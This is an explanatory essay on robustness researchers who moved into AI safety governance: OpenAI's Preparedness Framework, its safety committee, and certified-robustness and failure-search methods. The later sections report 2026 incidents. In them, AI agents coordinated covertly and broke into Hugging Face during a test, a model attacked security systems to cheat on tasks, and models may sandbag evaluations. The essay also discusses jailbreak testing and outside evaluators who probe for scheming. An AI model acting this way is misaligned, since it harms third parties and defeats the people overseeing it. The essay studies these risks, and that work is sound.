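Two smaller findings are relevant to Madry's later job. When the allowed changes were large, networks trained against a one-step attack learned to resist only that attack and failed against the repeated one. The group also noticed that an earlier paper had reported 70 per cent accuracy with ε at 0.7. That figure can't reflect real robustness, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture the same grey.

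### Grading the danger of a model

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in *Frontier risk and preparedness* and put Madry in charge of capability tests, internal red teaming and a policy for developing risky models. The work was partly political. In December 2023 he gave a US Senate forum a written statement about catastrophic risk (*Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*). The same month he presented the team in the governance session of a research meeting (*Preparedness @ OpenAI*, 2023). He told Axios, "We really need to have science" (*OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk*, 2023).

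On 18 December the company published OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). It defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or severe harm or death to many people. It tracked four categories of risk:

- cybersecurity
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- persuasion
- model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research unaided

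OpenAI would grade each model in every category as Low, Medium, High or Critical, once before adding safeguards and once after.

| Level | What it meant for cybersecurity | What it triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Help only with side tasks such as translation | No new restriction |
| Medium | Skilled attackers save a lot of time, for example working more than twice as fast | No new restriction |
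| High | With tools, the model finds and demonstrates valuable attacks on well-protected targets without human help | Tighter security against theft; no release until safeguards bring the grade down to Medium |
| Critical | With tools, the model does this for flaws of every severity in all software projects, or invents and carries out new attacks from a general goal | No further development, apart from safety work, until safeguards bring the grade down to High |

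A model's worst category decided what OpenAI could do with it. If P(c) is the grade in category c after safeguards, OpenAI could release the model only if

the maximum over c of P(c) ≤ Medium,

and could develop it further only if that maximum was no higher than High. A model that could do High-level hacking could therefore still go on sale if its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI would have to guard it more closely anyway, since a thief could remove the safeguards.

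To grade a model before safeguards, testers had to look for the "worst known case". They would fine-tune a version of the model for the misuse in question, leave out its safeguards and use their best prompts. They would repeat the tests during training, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled.

Madry's team could only report its findings and make recommendations. An internal advisory group reviewed the findings, and the chief executive or a delegate made the decision, which the board could overrule. Zico Kolter later chaired the board's safety committee.

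### Two kinds of worst case

In both robust training and the framework, people search for the worst outcome, make changes to reduce it, and search again. Both also tend to underestimate how bad that outcome could be. An attack on a classifier gives only a lower bound on the damage an attacker could do, because a better attack may exist, and a test of a language model gives only a lower bound on what a determined person could get out of it. The rule about fine-tuning a model and removing its safeguards before testing is what one would expect from a researcher who had seen networks withstand weak attacks and fail against strong ones.

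In 2017, Madry's group could write down everything the attacker was allowed to do, and a computer could calculate the model's error for any choice the attacker made. Nobody can list all the ways someone might use a language model, and the harm also depends on that person's skill, equipment and luck. A model would reach High for persuasion if its content was about as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", which is hard to turn into a test. OpenAI's sample scorecard described more concrete experiments, such as comparing biologists who had a model and a search engine with biologists who had only the search engine, but it left the results as "X%". Two reasonable people could disagree about the grade after reading the same persuasion study, whereas one line of arithmetic was enough to discredit a reported result in the pixel work.

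OpenAI called its thresholds speculative. Someone trained in hazard analysis, which starts from the accidents a whole system could cause, might have set them differently.

Testers also have no equivalent of running 100,000 searches and checking that the answers agree. In one of the examples in OpenAI's framework, the team discovers a much more effective way to prompt a model and revises its forecast, now expecting cybersecurity risk to reach Critical within six months. Nobody can tell how many other discoveries could change a forecast that much.

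Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, wrote that the document had exceeded his expectations. But he thought the Critical thresholds were too high, and warned that the scheme relied on people honouring its spirit and not gaming the metrics. Designers of classifier defences can fool themselves about a metric too, as the broken defences showed, but anyone could download Madry's networks and attack them. Outsiders can test an unreleased model this way only if the company gives them access. OpenAI promised independent audits, at intervals that its advisory group would set.

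### Reassignment and departure

Seven months after the framework appeared, OpenAI moved Madry to another job, as Stephanie Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that Madry was working on a new and very important research project, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports* (2024). A spokesperson said he would have a bigger role in the research organisation. CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* described the new job as focused on AI reasoning and noted that the move came less than a week before Democratic senators wrote to Altman with questions about safety. Since the letter came after the move, the timing gives no reason to think the letter caused it.

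Two OpenAI executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, took over the team. Verdict reported that Altman called this part of "unifying our safety work". Reuters had earlier reported that the researcher Tejal Patwardhan would manage much of the team's work. Candela later left the team as well, and a spokesperson said that several teams now shared the preparedness work.

OpenAI took Madry, a well-known robustness researcher, off its main project on catastrophic risk and assigned him to work on making models more capable. Even if academics bring useful skills to AI companies, the companies may use those skills outside safety work. OpenAI later said that advances in reasoning let it release better models more often, and that its safety tests had to become faster to keep up.

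Madry has since left OpenAI. According to AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*, which summarises a report by The Verge, he planned to start a venture on the economic effects of AI.

### The 2025 revision and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI rewrote much of the scheme after Madry's reassignment. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept only three tracked categories: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved persuasion to its other policies and nuclear threats to a list of topics for further research. It also dropped the Low and Medium levels, which it said had played no operational part in the work.

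Models rated High still could not be released without adequate safeguards. At the Critical level, OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. It replaced the risk grade given after safeguards with a written report on whether the safeguards reduced the risk enough. Automated tests now had pass marks set in advance, but OpenAI made the final decision about a risk level by "holistic judgment". A new clause let OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without them, provided it met certain conditions, including publicly acknowledging the change.

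Some of the changes would look familiar to a robustness researcher. OpenAI acknowledged that any one-time test gives a lower bound on a model's abilities. It also began to study "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in a test than it would in real use. A sandbagging model would be trying to mislead the people testing it, which the 2017 classifier could not do.

OpenAI first applied the Critical level to a model in 2026. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the classification. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed ones.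 Astra used two previously unknown flaws while solving it. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

OpenAI had changed the relevant definition since Madry's time. In 2023 a model had to be able to attack "all software projects", while the 2025 wording requires only "many hardened real-world critical systems". The published evidence fits the newer wording much better. Astra might also have qualified under the 2023 definition, because it covered a model that could invent and carry out new attacks from a general goal, a provision OpenAI kept. But that case is less clear, which gives some support to Mowshowitz's complaint that the original bar was too high.

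The consequences for Astra are also hard to attribute to the framework alone. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back certain larger runs for longer. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it gave both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening its safeguards. OpenAI used one post to declare Astra Critical and to announce that the safeguards were good enough for release.

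Most of those safeguards are against misuse. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round them, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 91.5 per cent is an average over attempts OpenAI already knew about, but the standard in Madry's 2017 paper is how well a model does against the best attack anyone can find. OpenAI also monitors what people do with the model and restricts access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

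OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave without a malicious user. It gave the model very hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did. This is evidence about alignment, and the 2023 framework had already required something similar, since it called for dependable evidence that a Critical model would not start Critical-level tasks on its own. Astra's result shows only that these tests found no failure, and it is weaker evidence if the model might have recognised the test.

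Little of this can be credited to Madry. He set up the team and led it when OpenAI published the first framework, but the document lists no individual authors, and he had left the team two years before OpenAI classified Astra. Other organisations had already published similar policies, as OpenAI acknowledged at the time. A good security engineer would also have insisted on testing models without their safeguards. The strongest evidence for his influence is the emphasis on worst-case testing, which closely matches his earlier research and remained in the 2025 rewrite, though no public source shows that he introduced it.

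## Zico Kolter: from certified defences to chairing OpenAI's safety committee

Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, the board could overrule the chief executive on whether a model was safe enough to release. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the board in August 2024 and became chair of its Safety and Security Committee the next month. He kept his university post and does the OpenAI work part-time. The committee can halt a release, which gives him more formal power over a leading AI company than either Carlini or Madry had.

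Kolter's academic speciality was certified robustness, which means proving that no change to an image up to a stated size will make a model misclassify it, rather than searching for such changes. As a committee chair he has no comparable proofs, and mostly has to judge evidence gathered by the company he oversees.

### A guarantee made from noise

In 2019 the usual methods for certifying neural networks did not work on large ones. Exact methods, which determine whether a harmful change to the input exists, had worked only on networks with up to about 100,000 internal values. Even the faster methods, which sometimes fail to certify a safe answer, did not work on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter avoided this problem in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) by using randomized smoothing, which does not require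 analysing the network. Two other groups had already proposed the technique but had proved weaker guarantees.

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g:

1. Make many copies of the picture x and add different random noise to each.
2. Let f label every copy.
3. Answer with the label that f gave most often.

The noise η follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ in each pixel value. In symbols,

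g(x) = the label c for which P( f(x + η) = c ) is largest.

If an attacker changes x by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies also moves by δ. The old and new clouds overlap, so the share of copies that get each label can change by only a limited amount. That limit depends on the length of δ relative to σ. Length is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

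Let pA be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer after any change shorter than

R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) ).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 0.9 into about 1.28 and 0.1 into about −1.28. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then

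R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

A change of that length could move one pixel value by 163 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or 100 values by 16 each.

To see why the formula works, take the case of two labels and imagine the classifier that would be worst for the defender. All we know is that f gives the top label to 90 per cent of the noisy copies. The other 10 per cent do most harm if they all lie in the direction the attacker is pushing, behind a flat boundary. For that classifier, a change of length d reduces the top label's share to

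Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ ),

where Φ turns a position on the bell curve back into a probability. With the numbers above, a change of length 0.5 reduces the share from 90 to about 61 per cent, so the top label still wins. A change of 0.7 reduces it to about 45 per cent, and g gives a different answer. The share reaches one half at 0.64.

Cohen and colleagues proved that no classifier with the same pA does worse than this one, so the guarantee holds regardless of f's internal structure. They also proved that pA and pB alone can't guarantee a larger radius, because the worst classifier would violate that guarantee.

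However, nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network. Researchers estimate it from a limited number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only at a chosen level of confidence, and certifying a large radius takes many copies. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, one can be 99.9 per cent confident that pA is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 1.23 when σ is 0.5. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius is still only about 1.9.

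On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reported these results:

| Noise σ | Guaranteed radius | Correct on unaltered photographs | Correct, with the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 1.00 | 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

The top row means that for about half the test photographs, the new classifier was right and no change shorter than 0.5 could make it wrong. This guarantee covers even attacks nobody has invented yet, which Madry's group could not promise for its networks. But the radius is small. Nobody would notice if every value in a 224-by-224-pixel colour picture moved by one step out of 255, yet that change has a length of about 1.5. More noise can give a larger radius, but it also makes the classifier worse at ordinary photographs.

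### Why the meaning of a sentence has no radius

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) sets out a general version of randomized smoothing that is not limited to images or Gaussian noise, and uses it to defend against an attacker who corrupts the labels in a training set. This version still requires someone to choose a distance before proving anything.

The number of words that differ between two sentences is an unreliable measure of how much their meanings differ. "Take this with alcohol" and "never take this with alcohol" differ by one word and give opposite advice. "Don't drink while you're on these tablets" shares almost no words with the second sentence but gives nearly the same advice. A researcher could soundly prove that a classifier's verdict survives the replacement of any two words, but some of those replacements could reverse the sentence's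 meaning.

One could instead use the positions that a language model assigns to sentences internally, where similar meanings often end up close together. But because the model itself computes those positions, an error in how it interprets a sentence may put that sentence in the wrong place, and a guarantee based on the distance would include that error.

The attacker also has no original sentence to stay close to, because someone who wants dangerous advice can ask for it in any words. When a model acts on its own for hours, the harm may come from a series of steps that each look reasonable, and then it is unclear what the distance should measure.

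By 2023 Kolter was working on language models. According to OpenAI (2024), his team developed automated ways to assess the models' safety that year and showed that existing safeguards could fail. He could not apply his theorem on certified defences to that problem, but he could bring to OpenAI the habit of asking exactly what a safety claim covers, how confident its makers are, and whether it rests on a proof or on a failed search for attacks.

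### The committee's powers

When OpenAI announced Kolter's appointment on 8 August 2024, the committee's job was to make recommendations, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of its members. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, said Kolter would add "deep technical understanding". In September OpenAI made the committee an independent oversight body chaired by Kolter, The Decoder reported, and Altman left it. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Kolter was the only one of the four with a career in AI research.

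A change in OpenAI's corporate structure then strengthened the committee's position. OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a business, and its first restructuring plan would have ended that control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware objected, but in October 2025 they accepted a new plan under which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of a new for-profit company. The foundation owns about 26 per cent of that company, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

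The terms appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and, in similar words, in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Four of them concern Kolter's work directly:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit. California also required a contract that gives it an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security actions.
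- It can require safeguards, and can halt a release even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it.
- Its chair sits on the nonprofit board and not on the company's board, but may attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profits.

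The committee can halt the release of a model even if it has met the thresholds. That power would make sense to anyone from Kolter's field, because a good score may only mean that the tests were weak.

Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, Associated Press). But they make those powers harder to remove quietly, because OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before materially changing them. The memorandum also names Kolter as the initial chair.

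Not For Private Gain, a group of OpenAI's critics, said in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the deal was contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original plan. The group's follow-up (2026), written by lawyers at two advocacy organisations, points out that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions count as "safety and security". Both states' terms mention halting a release, but neither mentions halting a training run or an internal test. This is a large gap, because the trouble in 2026 began in internal tests.

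### Two formal delays

In November 2025 O'Brien asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one. Kolter declined to answer because the committee's proceedings are confidential.

Kolter answered six months later, when he testified on 12 May 2026 in the lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had brought against the company and Altman. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain cites, he said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that many other times its requests for information or more data before its final review had held up a model. He also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial, also reported the formal delays, along with the figure of about 200 people working on safety at OpenAI.

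Kolter's sworn testimony about the delays is the best evidence that the committee does more than approve whatever management sends it. But he did not identify the models, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the delays lasted or what the committee wanted fixed. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee asked for things management did not mind giving.

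One would hope that a robustness researcher, who has seen many defences look good because their designers tested them badly, would request more data, but any careful director might have made the same requests. We would need to know what Kolter asked for, and whether the answer changed the decision, before crediting his training.

### The 2026 incidents

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, after warning signs that began in May. Not For Private Gain pieced together the timeline from OpenAI's disclosures and outside reports. Staff noticed that agents meant to be isolated from one another were exchanging messages on an improvised board. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI patched before resuming testing three days later. About 1,200 agents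 eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 joined the attack. OpenAI realised its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

All of those decisions were about tests, not releases. A committee that meets to review finished models could have done its job well without knowing about those decisions. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about the earlier problems. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation.

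In August OpenAI paused some training and slowed work on GPT-6 Astra, as its own framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new controls would add an average of 20 per cent to the computing needed for parts of training. OpenAI told reporters that the Hugging Face break-in had made the controls more urgent, but that they were not a direct reaction to it. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September.

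On 9 September Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit board and Kolter's committee. While at OpenAI, Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train language models on people's judgements. He left in 2021 to found the Alignment Research Center. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the AI industry as a whole was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, but called these figures subjective beliefs, not the output of a model.

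Christiano's reasons are about alignment. He argues that AI systems may soon automate AI research and improve very quickly. He also argues that agents could learn to undermine human control and hide what they have done, because developers train them to earn as much reward as possible. He thinks the recent incidents show that this danger is not merely theoretical.

Kolter had described the committee's work differently in his interview with O'Brien ten months earlier. He mentioned malicious text that tricks an agent into leaking data, the security of model weights, people who use models to design weapons, and chatbots that harm their users' mental health. Most of these involve a human attacker, and none involves agents that attack someone without being asked to. He was only giving examples, so this does not show that he had overlooked the problem. But the July break-in was much closer to Christiano's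 field than to Kolter's.

Christiano's arrival may also meet a requirement in the 2025 agreements, which gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who sits only on the nonprofit board. Not For Private Gain had complained that nobody filled this role. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano is a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he appears to satisfy Delaware's version of the requirement. Whether he satisfies California's version is less clear, because it calls for a "current" nonprofit director, which could mean someone who was already on the board in October 2025.

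Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by the time Christiano joined, and OpenAI did not answer questions about his position, according to *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026). A user account posted this report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, so it deserves some caution. According to the same report, the committee makes the final decision on new releases, including Astra. Kolter may have had good reasons for staying quiet, since staff may tell directors less if they discuss confidential reviews in public. But Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and outsiders can verify very little about the committee.

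In its next big decision, in September, OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI presented the choice as its own, which is a reason not to credit it to Kolter and Christiano.

| When | What OpenAI did | What is publicly known about the committee's part |
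|---|---|---|
| Before May 2026 | Delayed some models | It formally requested two delays and caused others by asking for more information |
| June and July | Let the cybersecurity tests continue, then restarted them after a crash | Nothing, including whether anyone told it about the warning signs |
| After the break-in | Investigated what had happened | OpenAI gave it oversight of the investigation |
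| August | Slowed Astra and paused some training | No decision by the committee |
| September | Released Astra | It reportedly had the final say, but its reasoning is not public |
| September | Shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No decision by the committee |
| November | Began a trial of outside evaluators | No decision by the committee |

The committee may have pushed for the pauses in private, or OpenAI may have paused because it expected the committee to object. Either would count as successful oversight but leave no public record. The two formal delays are the only decisions one can confidently credit to the committee, and both came before the incidents.

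### The outside evaluators

Better evidence for the committee, and for the public, could come from people who do not work for OpenAI. On 12 September Altman pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations for a pilot. The terms, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length, give each a different task:

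- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed.
- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
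- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

This work is about alignment, and thezvi's writer considers all four good choices. But he thinks the access falls well short of Altman's pledge, and notes that nobody will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also called the pilot a retreat from the pledge. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, contrasts the promised access with a much more restrictive pilot.

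Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve the evaluators' staff and choose which employees they may talk to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, so it is not neutral, but the published terms support much of the article's criticism. For example, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions.

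Adversarial-robustness researchers would recognise these restrictions. An evaluator who can examine only one training run, or speak only to approved people, is like an attacker who may try only some of the possible changes. If the evaluator finds nothing, that is little evidence about the parts OpenAI kept out of reach. Kolter is well placed to explain this to the rest of the board, and his committee has the authority to ask for more access.

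### Gray Swan AI and the missing recusal rule

Kolter also has a commercial interest in AI safety. OpenAI disclosed in its 2024 announcement that he was chief technical adviser to Gray Swan AI, a start-up that sells safety testing. He says in his biography that he is also a co-founder, which matters more because founders usually own shares.

The interest could bias him either way. If his committee demands more outside testing, firms like Gray Swan may get more business from OpenAI or from competitors that copy its standards, which would give him a reason to be too strict. But a testing firm also benefits from good relations with the largest AI companies, so its founder might hesitate to embarrass one of them. He also sees confidential information about unreleased models that would be valuable to anyone who sells tests. There is no public evidence that any of this has affected a decision.

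The usual remedy is recusal, in which a director leaves the room when a subject affects their interests. OpenAI promised California "robust" conflict-of-interest policies, but Not For Private Gain found that it had not disclosed the details. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Kolter must recuse himself when the committee considers a test that Gray Swan ran or might sell.

Some of the other protections in the California memorandum do not apply to Kolter. The requirement for a majority of independent directors, and the promise that those directors will have no relationship that could compromise their judgement, apply to the company's board, where he has no seat. Annual training on directors' duties is compulsory only for people who sit on both boards. He has a general duty of loyalty to the nonprofit under Delaware law, and the rule about considering only the mission appears to cover the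 committee's decisions too. These rules limit which interests he may consider, but they do not bar him from taking part in decisions.

Until Christiano joined, Kolter was the member best able to judge a safety test, so recusal would also have deprived the committee of his expertise in the discussions that most needed it. With Christiano there, OpenAI could adopt a strict recusal rule without leaving the committee short of technical knowledge.

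Other directors besides Kolter have outside interests. Not For Private Gain notes that two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. Their interest in OpenAI's products is easier to interpret than his, since customers generally want new models sooner.

### Expertise without time or staff

Even some of OpenAI's opponents approved of Kolter's appointment. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told O'Brien that Kolter had "the sort of background that makes sense for this role". OpenAI had sent a subpoena to Calvin's home during its dispute with Musk, so he had little reason to flatter the company. He called himself cautiously optimistic, particularly if the committee could hire staff and play a robust role, but warned that the commitments might be just words on paper.

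Calvin co-wrote Not For Private Gain's 2026 review, which found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit had hired people to give away money. At the Musk trial, Taylor described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That is hard to reconcile with the nonprofit's committee being meant to check the company's safety decisions. So the critics mainly object that the committee lacks resources, which a more expert chair would not change.

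The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in gives an idea of how much work is involved. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit had six days on site, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. All three were specialists examining a single incident, whereas Kolter is responsible for overseeing all of OpenAI's models while also running a university department and advising at least two companies.

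Kolter's technical training probably helps him most when management brings the committee a claim and some evidence. Someone who has proved theorems about robustness can tell when a test shows less than the people who ran it think, and can ask for the missing experiment. A lawyer or a general would need an adviser for that. But the training does little to reveal problems that nobody reports. When OpenAI's staff decided in June to let the test continue, the committee needed either someone inside the company who would tell it what was happening or its own investigators.

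## DeepMind's robustness group: from image classifiers to language models

Carlini, Madry and Kolter each took up a role at a new organisation, with Carlini leaving DeepMind for Anthropic. Some other robustness researchers at DeepMind moved to language models without leaving the company. Jonathan Uesato, for example, worked with colleagues on proving properties of image classifiers in 2018 and helped train a chatbot in 2022.

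*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) set out the programme of DeepMind's Robust and Verified Deep Learning group. The group's seven members were Pushmeet Kohli, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, Jonathan Uesato, Sven Gowal, Chongli Qin, Robert Stanforth and Po-Sen Huang. Following software engineering, they defined a bug as any behaviour that breaks the specification. They proposed to search for worst cases, train models to satisfy their specifications, and prove that the models do.

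They were also concerned about failures that no attacker had caused. DeepMind had trained agents that navigated mazes as well as people did on average, yet completely failed to find the goal in some surprisingly simple mazes. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that interviewed Kohli, described his work alongside that of DeepMind colleagues who studied agents' incentives and side effects as part of the company's AI safety agenda.

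Kohli and his colleagues also acknowledged that correct behaviour is often hard to specify precisely. They wanted future systems to start from partial human specifications and learn the rest from feedback. This part of the programme later mattered most for language models, although the group's strongest results in 2019 were on images.

### Proofs from centres and radii

In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) illustrate why they wanted proofs. A small network still recognised a handwritten eight after a 200-step attack run from ten starting points, but an exhaustive search found a permitted change that made the network read it as a two.

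Interval bound propagation avoids searching by following every permitted change through the network at once. It replaces each value in the network with a range, which has a centre μ and a radius r. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds a constant b, so the new range has

μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W|r.

|W| means the weights without their minus signs. The radii always add up because an attacker can push each input in whichever direction does most harm.

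Take one neuron with two inputs, 0.6 and 0.3, and let the attacker change each by up to 0.1. If the weights are 2 and −3 and b is 0.5, then

μ′ = 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8

r′ = 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5.

The neuron's output must lie between 0.3 and 1.3. Many networks then set negative values to zero, so one applies the same rule to both ends of the range. The network is provably robust for that picture if, at the last layer, the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest possible score.

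The ranges include every possible value, but they can be far too wide. Suppose a second neuron computes the same sum as the first, and the next layer subtracts one output from the other. The result is always 0. But the calculation keeps only the two ranges and doesn't record that the values are always equal, so it gives a centre of 0 and a radius of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. This range includes results that no picture could produce. More layers add more of this excess width, and in a deep network with ordinary training the final ranges may be too wide to prove anything.

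Gowal and colleagues reduced the slack by using the ranges during training. They had the network lower its error on both the ordinary picture and the worst scores the ranges allowed, and slowly raised the permitted change from zero. This made the networks easier to check. With changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST, the ranges alone were enough to prove that no attack could push the error rate above 8.21 per cent, compared with a previous best of 19.32 per cent. A slow, exact solver lowered the 8.21 figure only to 8.05 per cent.

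The method was also fast. One pass through the MNIST training data took 3.5 seconds on a small network, compared with two minutes for a rival method that grew out of Kolter's work. This speed let the group certify larger networks. Its three networks for small pictures had about 8,300, 47,000 and 230,000 internal values, and its largest, for ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, had 1.8 million.

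That last network was provably right on only about 6 per cent of the photographs, even though the attacker could change each pixel value by just one step out of 255. Training for the guarantee also made the network less accurate on unaltered photographs. It got 84 per cent of them wrong, compared with 49 per cent for a network with ordinary training. In an abstract for a 2021 talk at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a collaborator of the team reported progress but said it was still a challenge to find precise verification methods that could handle large networks.

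### Looking for rare failures

Searching for failures requires a way to recognise them but not a proof, so it is easier to use outside image classification. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tried it in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* on two agents trained with rewards in a simulator. One drove a car and failed if it hit a wall, and the other controlled a human-like body and failed if it fell over.

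Random testing is a poor way to find rare failures. To be reasonably confident that a car crashes less than once in 100 million miles, testers have to drive it at least 100 million miles. The standing agent typically fell once in about 110,000 runs, and it had been trained for only about 300,000. Someone who tested it for a few thousand runs would probably have concluded that it never fell.

Uesato and colleagues got round this by learning from the agent's earlier, clumsier versions:

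1. During training, record the starting conditions of each run and whether the agent failed.
2. Use these records to train a separate network, f, to predict the chance of failure from any starting condition.
3. Draw many random starting conditions and run the finished agent from the one that f rates most dangerous.
4. Repeat until the agent fails.

A failure found this way says little about how common failures are, because the tester has deliberately picked hard cases. To estimate the failure rate, Uesato's group used a related procedure that favours dangerous starts and then corrects for doing so. If p(x) is how often a starting condition x occurs normally, and q(x) is how often the tester chooses it, then

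estimated failure rate = average of [ (p(x) / q(x)) × c ],

where c is 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it doesn't. A failure from a start that the tester chose ten times too often counts as one tenth of a failure. Even if f predicts badly, the estimate is right on average as long as f never rules out a start completely. However, if f underrates some kinds of failure and the tester does few runs, the estimate will often be too low.

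| Task | Agent | Random testing | Guided testing | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure (median runs) | Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one failure (median runs) | Standing | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three (runs) | Driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three (runs) | Standing | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

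For the standing agent, the expected time to find a failure fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train f. The group also compared 50 versions of this agent. In random testing, 36 of them never fell, which left no basis for choosing between them. With guided testing, the group quickly eliminated the worst and picked a version more than three times as reliable.

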